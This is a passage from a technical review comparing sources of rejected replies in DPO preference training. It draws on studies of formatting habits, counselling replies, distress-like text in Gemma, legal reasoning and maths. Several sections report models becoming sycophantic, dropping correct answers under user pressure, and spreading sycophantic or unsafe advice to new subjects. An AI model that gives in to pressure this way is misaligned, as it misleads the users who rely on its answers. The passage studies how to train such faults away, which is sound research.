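One of Geng and colleagues' experiments complicates this account, because training on artificial pairs greatly changed a single habit. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct used an average of 5.9 bold section headings per reply. The researchers built replies with exactly two or three headings and trained the model on pairs of them.

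| Chosen reply | Rejected reply | Headings per reply after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 3 headings | 2 headings | 81.1 |
| 2 headings | 3 headings | 1.1 |
| 3 headings | 3 headings | 6.1 |

The run that trained the model to prefer two headings to three would count as a success if a developer regarded too many headings as a fault. The rejected replies had only about half as many headings as the model normally wrote, so they showed a milder form of the fault, but the model still almost stopped using headings. This is good evidence that a negative doesn't have to match the model's own failures closely.

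Headings are an especially easy case, though, because the model makes every one with the same pair of asterisks. Training against headings in one reply therefore affects much the same prediction in every other reply. Lecturing has no such marker, so training against scripted lectures may not reduce the model's own lecturing.

The jump from 6 headings to 81 also shows that DPO can push a model far beyond the chosen replies. The model was trained to prefer three headings to two, and it learned to use more headings, turning nearly every word into one. Training against confrontation overshot in a similar way and left the counsellor with too little direction.

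### Real and model-written negatives in personalised writing

Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization*, compared two sources of negatives. They trained LLaMA2-7B to write Amazon book reviews in the style of particular users, using a dataset of 1,698 review tasks. For plain DPO, the chosen reply was the user's own review, and the rejected reply was either another user's review or text from a language model.

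Jin and colleagues also tested four methods of selecting pairs. CoPE and DICE, from earlier work, use the probability the model assigns to each candidate. The two methods Jin and colleagues developed select for a large difference in ROUGE, a measure of how many words a text shares with the user's real review. The table reports ROUGE-1, which counts matching single words, and METEOR, which also counts related word forms and synonyms.

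| Method | ROUGE-1, other users' reviews | ROUGE-1, model-written | METEOR, other users' reviews | METEOR, model-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 0.360 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.314 |
| CoPE | 0.333 | 0.341 | 0.273 | 0.311 |
| DICE | 0.302 | 0.339 | 0.245 | 0.242 |
| ROUGE difference | 0.377 | 0.383 | 0.339 | 0.301 |
| ROUGE difference, favouring pairs the model misranks | 0.375 | 0.386 | 0.344 | 0.299 |

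Plain DPO did better with real reviews on both measures. Jin and colleagues still conclude that model-written negatives can replace real ones, because their own two methods scored slightly higher on ROUGE-1 with the model-written ones. But those methods select pairs by ROUGE, so part of any improvement on ROUGE comes from the selection itself. On METEOR, the two methods scored about 0.04 lower with model-written negatives, a larger change than their gain on ROUGE-1.

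Plain DPO may have done worse with model-written negatives because people wrote every chosen reply and a model wrote every rejected one. The policy could lower its loss by learning to distinguish human text from machine text, the kind of shortcut suspected in *More is Less*. When the rejected reply is another customer's review, people wrote both replies, so the policy has to learn some other difference between them.

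Results on three other writing tasks fit that explanation. Plain DPO with model-written negatives left the policy worse than imitation alone had. On abstracts for academic papers, ROUGE-1 fell from 0.367 to 0.249. Training was fairly long, at five passes through the data, so overtraining could also be the cause.

The negatives in this study are other customers' reviews, which may be good but in the wrong style, and model-written texts, which are ordinary attempts at the task. None of them has a scripted fault, so the study is more useful as a warning about mismatched sources than as a test of personas.

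### A fault that came in with the preferred replies

In their Olmo 3 experiments, Blank and colleagues measured only how often the model dropped a correct answer under pressure. Training the policy to prefer Qwen3-32B's replies to Qwen3-0.6B's made this much more common, and swapping the labels almost eliminated it. These preference pairs follow the delta-learning recipe, so a method that raises average quality can also make a model more sycophantic.

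The run with swapped labels is more interesting for a developer who wants to remove a fault, because the policy gave in much less than before DPO, although it had written neither half of any pair. So training on borrowed text can reduce a fault in a model's own conversations. But the run also trained the policy to prefer a very weak model's answers, so it may have given in less for a poor reason, such as failing to process the user's objection.

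Swapping the labels changes both the chosen and the rejected reply in every pair. It therefore can't show whether the trained model learned sycophancy from the larger model's replies, or whether training it away from the smaller model's replies removed some habit that had protected against sycophancy. Keeping Qwen3-32B's replies as the chosen ones and replacing only the rejected ones would help separate these explanations.

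A model can certainly pick up a fault from chosen replies that show it openly. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters to imitate sycophantic answers to legal or medical questions. The models were then about as sycophantic on other subjects, including finance, security and sport, as on the subject they had trained on. Unsafe advice also spread to new subjects, but generally less completely.

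This was imitation, with no rejected replies, so its success is weak evidence of how well the same texts would work as negatives. Imitation can turn a reply the model gives one time in a thousand into its usual reply, whereas DPO can only remove that one in a thousand, unless the effect spreads to other replies. Developers who script flawed personas carefully should therefore check the chosen replies at least as carefully, because any unwanted trait those replies share may have more room to increase than the scripted fault has to decrease.

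### Scripted faults in peer support

Chandra and colleagues trained three small models against scripted faults. They first fine-tuned the models on the chosen replies to 3,118 posts by people seeking mental health support, then ran DPO using GPT-4.1's unhelpful replies as the negatives. Comparing the models before and after DPO gives a rough idea of what the scripted negatives added.

The main measure, *strategy alignment*, is the share of a reply's suggestions that match the advice in the chosen replies to similar posts.

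| Model | Untrained | After fine-tuning | After fine-tuning and DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| MediPhi | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.47 |

Fine-tuning produced almost all of the improvement, and DPO added almost nothing. This is weak evidence against scripted negatives, because strategy alignment doesn't measure the faults that GPT-4.1 wrote into the rejected replies. A reply that suggests seeing a therapist while belittling the person's distress would score the same as a kind reply with the same suggestion, so the models could have become less dismissive without any change in the score. They may also have been dismissive so rarely after fine-tuning that DPO had little to correct.

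DPO did seem to change what the models wrote about. Chandra and colleagues measured how closely the topics of each model's replies matched those of the chosen replies. On posts about trauma and abuse, Gemma's score was 3% below its untrained level after fine-tuning and 33% below it after DPO. Across the five groups of communities, Qwen's score fell by 2% to 13% after fine-tuning and by 7% to 16% after DPO. The replies had drifted from the subject of the post towards general talk about support.

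So the DPO stage probably changed the models' own replies, but in an unintended way. It isn't clear whether the scripted negatives caused this. DPO can make chosen replies less likely along with rejected ones, whatever their source, and the rejected replies in this dataset differed from the chosen ones in other ways besides their faults.

A matched test would repeat the DPO stage with the same posts and chosen replies, but use each model's own unhelpful replies as the rejected ones. It would then count dismissive, moralizing and controlling replies from the models trained each way. None of these studies compares persona-written negatives with a model's own failures. Collecting the models' own unhelpful replies would be informative even before training. If the fine-tuned models wrote too few to fill a dataset, most of the scripted ones were probably correcting faults the models no longer had.

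## Getting negatives closer to the model's own failures

A developer who doubts that scripted lectures resemble the policy's own can sample replies from the policy and use the failures as negatives. This is practical when the fault is common, but for a rare fault the developer may still need a script, which can be based on errors the policy has made. The developer can also use the flawed persona to score the policy's replies instead of having it write new ones.

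### Collecting real failures

In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) trained Gemma-3-27B, a Google model, against a fault that nobody had scripted. The model often produces text that resembles emotional distress when a user keeps rejecting its answers. To provoke this, the researchers gave it unsolvable number puzzles and told it after every attempt that it was wrong. Claude Sonnet 4 rated the most negative expression in each reply from 0 to 10. One reply that scored 6 includes the sentence "I am clearly failing spectacularly at this problem."

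They built the training set from these conversations:

1. They kept 280 replies that scored at least 3, all written without any instruction to be frustrated, as the rejected replies.
2. They sampled more replies with reassurance added to the user's messages, such as "You're naturally calm and centered when working through problems." They kept only conversations that scored 0 or 1 on every turn.
3. They deleted the reassurance and paired each frustrated reply with a calm one to the same puzzle at the same turn.
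4. They ran DPO for a single pass through the pairs.

Across all the tests, the share of replies scoring 5 or more fell from 35% to 0.3%. The training pairs covered only number puzzles and had at most three turns, but frustration also fell on factual questions, on requests taken from real chat logs, with insulting users and in eight-turn conversations.

Of the 280 rejected replies, 247 were mild, scoring 3 or 4, which is below the researchers' threshold for high frustration. The training still almost eliminated severe replies. A developer may not need many examples of a fault at its worst if milder versions are common.

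The rejected replies seem to have mattered. When Soligo and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma on 650 calm replies mixed with 500 ordinary examples, frustration didn't fall, and a variant with calm replies in the style of a teacher slightly increased it. But the comparison with DPO is confounded, because this fine-tuning also made replies much longer, which may have left more room for emotional language. On puzzles with rude or disappointed users, the average length rose from 447 words to 836, compared with 433 after DPO.

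The researchers also checked for side effects. Scores on maths, science and reasoning tests didn't drop, so the model hadn't learned to abandon hard problems. They also had another model improvise conversations of up to 20 turns designed to provoke anger, fear, depression or frustration. In these conversations, DPO brought Gemma's scores down to about the level of Llama-70B and Qwen-32B.

Another test started Gemma's reply with paraphrased text from a very frustrated reply and let the model continue. After DPO, 38% of the continuations still scored 5 or more. This was lower than before DPO but similar to the rate for the base model, which is Gemma before its training as an assistant. DPO made Gemma much less likely to begin a very frustrated reply, but it didn't reliably teach the model to recover partway through one.

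DPO might also have removed the emotional words while leaving whatever produced them. To check, Soligo and colleagues measured how strongly Gemma's middle layers favoured words for negative emotions as it processed frustrated conversations. After DPO, the peak fell from about 1.5 standard deviations above normal to about 0.5. Training only the last 20 layers wasn't enough, but training a few layers near the middle worked almost as well as training all of them. These results suggest that DPO changed more than the final choice of words, though they don't show whether the model has anything like emotions.

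The study is strong evidence that a few hundred on-policy negatives can change a model's own replies. It doesn't show that scripted negatives would have failed, because the researchers never trained Gemma against replies from a model told to act frustrated. They used one pass and a $\beta$ of 0.1, as in the counselling pilot, but a learning rate ten times as high, so a larger update may explain part of the difference between the two results.

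### Finding a good reply for each failure

A failure collected from the model still has to be paired with a chosen reply. In the Gemma study, the reassurance was a persona prompt used to generate the chosen replies. The same model wrote both replies in each pair, so their source couldn't help the policy distinguish them. Even with the reassurance, 10.5% of replies scored 5 or more, so the researchers had to filter them. The filter also wasn't perfect, since one chosen reply with a score of 0 includes the sentence "I feel terrible for leading you on a wild goose chase."

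*Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) also scripts only the good side, but uses a different model to write it. They describe the desired character in about ten first-person statements, such as "I am not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter". A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, receives these statements and writes the chosen replies. The model being trained answers the same prompts without the statements, and its replies become the rejected ones. The rejected side therefore needs one sample per prompt and no judge.

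The researchers trained three small models in this way to adopt 11 characters, including a sarcastic one, a loving one and a malicious one. They then told each model to adopt one of two traits without saying which, and had a judge identify its choice. From many such choices they ranked about 150 traits for each model. Models with the same intended character became much more alike, with the average correlation between the three models' rankings rising from 0.44 before training to 0.87 after it. However, the researchers also fine-tuned each model on 12,000 transcripts that it had generated in character, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of the preference pairs.

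This design has two drawbacks for a developer who wants to remove a single fault. First, GLM writes every chosen reply and the policy writes every rejected one, an arrangement that produced the least safe models in *More is Less*. Second, an AI counsellor trained this way could learn GLM's phrasing and continue to lecture, though learning GLM's manner may be harmless when the aim is to change a model's manner.

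The other drawback is that an ordinary reply isn't always bad. Training pushes down the probability of the unfiltered replies, but early on these pushes roughly cancel, so most of the effect comes from the chosen replies. Maiya and colleagues strengthen that effect with an extra loss term that trains the model to imitate the chosen replies directly. A developer whose counsellor lectures in a third of its replies should keep only the pairs in which the ordinary reply is a lecture.

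Editing the policy's own reply reduces the mismatch between sources. D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) proposed this in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*. A stronger model makes a limited set of improvements to a reply from the policy. The improved version becomes the chosen reply, and the policy's original reply, unchanged, becomes the rejected one. This reverses the tutoring method that spoils good replies.

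For example, an editor could take Qwen3-8B's reply about binge drinking, replace the correction with "Spread over an evening, it doesn't feel like much to you" and keep an open question at the end. The two replies would then differ mainly in whether they lecture the user. Each pair takes one call to a stronger model, plus the sampling and judging needed to find a failure. Training on such similar replies can also cause likelihood displacement, where the chosen reply becomes less probable, so the developer should track its probability during training.

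### What rare failures cost to collect

If the policy fails at rate $r$, collecting $n$ failures takes about $n/r$ samples. For 500 failures:

| Failure rate | Samples needed |
|---|---|
| 35%, as in Gemma's frustrated replies | 1,430 |
| 3.4%, as in Qwen2.5-7B's capitulations | 14,700 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 500,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 50 million |

At the counselling study's rate of about $8 for 4,909 replies, 14,700 samples would cost about $24 and 50 million would cost about $80,000.

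False alarms are an even bigger obstacle than price. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of the sound replies among 50 million samples, a person would have to read roughly a thousand flagged replies to find each real failure.

Negatives are much easier to collect when the developer knows what triggers the failure. In the Gemma tests, average frustration on impossible puzzles rose from 1.5 on the first turn to 5.5 on the eighth when the user kept rejecting the answers, but stayed flat when the user replied with words such as "Continue". A developer would have found many failures by sampling after repeated rejection, but few by sampling only first replies or polite conversations. This approach doesn't help if nobody knows the trigger.

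Scripts are therefore still useful for failures that are both rare and serious. A counselling model might, once in 100,000 conversations, tell a dependent drinker to stop overnight without medical help, which can cause dangerous withdrawal. A generator can write 500 versions of that advice for a few dollars, so the developer doesn't have to wait for the policy to produce any. Milder, more common related faults, such as careless medical advice, would also be worth collecting, since mild examples were enough for Gemma.

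It is hard to tell whether the scripts helped. If the trained model produced no failures in 300,000 samples, the developer could conclude with 95% confidence only that its failure rate is below 1 in 100,000, which was the rate before training. To have an 80% chance of detecting that training had halved the rate, the developer would need nearly 5 million samples from each version of the model. Reward accuracy doesn't show whether the rate fell, because it is measured only on the scripted pairs. Testing the model on prompts chosen to provoke the dangerous advice takes far fewer samples, but the result depends on whether the developer guessed the right prompts.

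### Scripting errors the model has made

A script can be based on evidence about the policy instead of a developer's guess. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LegalDrill*, did this for two small models, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-1.7B, that answer yes-or-no questions about contracts, privacy policies and tax law. Each round of the procedure has five steps:

1. The small model, called the student, answers the training questions and explains its reasoning.
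2. A larger model compares each answer with the correct one, diagnoses any error, and writes an instruction for reproducing it in another case. One example is "Ignore the time frame when calculating the limitation period".
3. The instructions go into a shared bank. For each question, the procedure draws several instructions from the bank at random.
4. The larger model plays a confused student who follows one of these instructions and reaches the wrong conclusion. It then sees this flawed answer and writes a correct one to pair with it.
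5. The student judges both answers, and the procedure keeps only pairs that mislead it.

For the last step, the student receives each answer and has to say whether it is "correct" or "incorrect". Let $s(y)$ be the probability it gives to "correct", as a share of the total for the two words. The difficulty of a pair is

$$\text{DS} = s(y_l) - s(y_w)$$

where $y_l$ is the flawed answer and $y_w$ the sound one. A positive score means that the student finds the flawed answer more convincing. The researchers keep pairs whose score exceeds a threshold, fine-tune the student on the chosen answers in the first round, and then run DPO. Most of the improvement came within two rounds, and 1,000 to 2,000 pairs were usually enough.

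With Qwen3-30B as the larger model, the accuracy of Qwen3-1.7B changed as follows:

| Questions | Before training | After training | Larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer contracts | 79% | 96% | 98% |
| Contract clauses | 87% | 93% | 96% |
| Tax law | 66% | 73% | 86% |
| Privacy policies | 47% | 85% | 83% |

The reasoning improved less evenly. On tax law, a judge model rated 37% of answers entirely free of errors before training and 42% after. Models trained with DPO were consistently more accurate than models that had only imitated the chosen answers.

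The procedure closes some parts of the distribution gap better than others. Each diagnosis adds an instruction to the bank, so common errors should appear there more often, and the scripts should roughly match how often the student makes each error. But drawing instructions at random separates an error from the question that triggered it, and the flawed answers are in the larger model's wording, not the student's. The difficulty filter partly compensates by removing flawed answers that the student easily recognises, but it may keep answers with errors that the student would never make itself.

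The paper's examples show both the promise and the weakness of diagnosis. In one, the question is whether an app's privacy policy describes outside companies collecting a device identifier. The student wrongly answers no because the quoted clause doesn't mention those companies, and the scripted answer gives much the same reason. However, the diagnosis printed with this example concerns location data, and its instruction is about how to judge a summary correctly, not how to get it wrong. The larger model may have produced a suitable error mainly because its prompt also required the wrong conclusion.

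Li and colleagues didn't compare diagnosed errors with errors invented without a diagnosis. They also didn't use the student's own wrong answers as the rejected replies, although the first step had already produced them. So the results show that the whole procedure works on these questions, but they don't show that diagnosis makes scripted negatives better. A developer with enough real wrong answers could try those before generating imitations.

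### Giving less weight to unlikely pairs

A developer who already has a scripted dataset can instead give less weight to pairs that the policy would be unlikely to write. Zhou and colleagues' method, WPO, does this with ordinary preference data. The weights add almost no computation because DPO already calculates the probability of each reply under the policy.

With scripted negatives, such weights can remove most of the data. A persona prompt is meant to produce replies that are unlikely under the ordinary prompt, so a low probability often means the script worked. In the earlier example of 20-token lectures, weighting by the probability of the whole reply would make a scripted lecture count for about one 500-millionth as much as one of the policy's own. Averaging over tokens shrinks the weight much less. The average log-probabilities differ by 1, so the scripted lecture keeps $e^{-1}$,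 or about 37%, of the weight. A cut-off at the range of the policy's own lectures would discard it.

Weighting can pick out the few scripted lectures that sound like the policy's own, which helps if there are thousands to choose from, but it doesn't create the missing examples. It is a poor choice for rare and serious failures. The policy gives those replies very little probability even when the script is realistic, so weighting would remove the pairs that the developer wrote the script to obtain.

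### Scoring replies with the flawed prompt

A persona prompt can also help score replies that it wasn't used to write. If a reply becomes much more likely when the model plays a lecturer, that reply is probably a lecture. DLMA, a 2024 method by Liu, Bai and colleagues, is an early example. It generates two replies with contrasting prompts, as RLCD does, but also compares the probability of each reply under both prompts to estimate which is better and by how much. It uses that estimate in a DPO-style loss.

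Pei, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Negative Self-Distillation*, apply the idea to single tokens in solutions that the policy has just written. The policy solves a maths problem, then writes a short description of a student with a bad habit that could spoil this solution. The description always begins "You are a student who...", names a tempting shortcut and forbids a check that would catch the mistake. A frozen copy of the starting model then processes the policy's solution twice, with and without the description. Each token $y_t$ receives the score

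$$G_t = \max\big(0,\; p_{\text{flawed}}(y_t) - p_{\text{plain}}(y_t)\big)$$

where $p_{\text{flawed}}$ and $p_{\text{plain}}$ are its probabilities with and without the description. If the description raises a token's probability from 0.2 to 0.5, the score is 0.3, and training makes that token less likely. If a comma has a probability of 0.99 both times, its score is 0 and training leaves it almost alone. The loss also limits the push on tokens that the policy is nearly certain of, and a penalty keeps the policy close to its starting point.

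The model being trained writes all the text, so the wording is realistic. The method doesn't need correct answers, and it uses one solution per problem. Average accuracy on seven maths tests rose by 2.3 points for Qwen3-1.7B, 7.5 for Qwen3-4B and 6.0 for Qwen3-8B. These results are with thinking mode, which produces long reasoning, turned off. With it on, Qwen3-4B gained 3.0 points.

The flawed persona is probably not why the training works. When Pei and colleagues replaced the persona description with a random Wikipedia passage, the training worked about as well. It was also faster, at 54 seconds per step instead of 68, because the policy no longer had to write descriptions. An unrelated passage doesn't describe any bad habit in mathematics, so the policy can't have been learning to avoid one.

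The training may instead have discouraged words that become more likely under any distraction. It also made Qwen3-4B check its work more, with expressions such as "Wait" appearing 7.5 times per answer instead of 3.6. The untrained model scores 76% on the 2024 AIME competition problems in thinking mode and 24% outside it, so the training may have brought out a behavior the model already had. A developer who tries this method with a lecturing persona should include an irrelevant text as a control.

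Pan, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *RLCSD*, replace the persona with the model's own mistakes. The policy writes several solutions to a problem, and a program checks the final answers. The model then rescores each solution after seeing either a correct reference solution or a wrong one that it wrote earlier. The prompt describes both references as correct, so the two versions differ only in the reference itself. For each token, the score is

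$$e_t = \log p_{\text{correct}}(y_t) - \log \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_{\text{wrong},k}(y_t)$$

where $K$ is the number of wrong references. The score changes the size of a reinforcement learning update at that token but can't reverse its direction, which depends on whether the final answer was right.

The subtraction serves the same purpose as matching two persona prompts. Any reference solution, right or wrong, makes the model write more directly. With a correct reference alone, the average change in log-probability was about three times as large for words such as "Wait" and "Therefore" as for numbers and mathematical symbols. Subtracting the effect of a wrong reference removes much of this shared change in style.

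For Qwen3-4B, the average scores were:

| Training | Maths | Logic puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.5 | 60.1 |
| Reinforcement learning without references | 77.0 | 63.1 |
| With correct references only | 74.8 | 61.5 |
| With correct and wrong references | 78.4 | 68.2 |

Adding the wrong references raised the maths average by 3.6 points and the logic average by 6.7. This tests the effect of negative information more directly than most DPO studies do, because the rest of the method stayed the same. But the method relies on a program that can check answers, and no such program can detect whether a counsellor has lectured.

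Pan and colleagues also found that a single wrong reference gives an unstable score, because wrong solutions differ so much. If a solution contains a sign error, a reference that misreads the question won't make that error more likely. They therefore average the probabilities over four wrong references.

Suppose a mistaken token has a probability of 0.05 after the correct reference and 0.02 after a wrong reference with an unrelated error. The score is log(0.05/0.02), or about +0.9, which wrongly marks the token as a sign of good reasoning. If three such references give 0.02 and a fourth, which contains the same mistake, gives 0.5, their average is 0.14 and the score becomes about −1.0, so one matching reference out of four is enough to correct it.

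The same problem could affect flawed personas. This policy lectures by asking leading questions about the client's health. A persona that says "you need to stop drinking" may not make those questions any more likely, so its score would miss them. A developer could average over several lecturing personas, or show the model some of its own lectures, and then check the scores against human-labelled replies.
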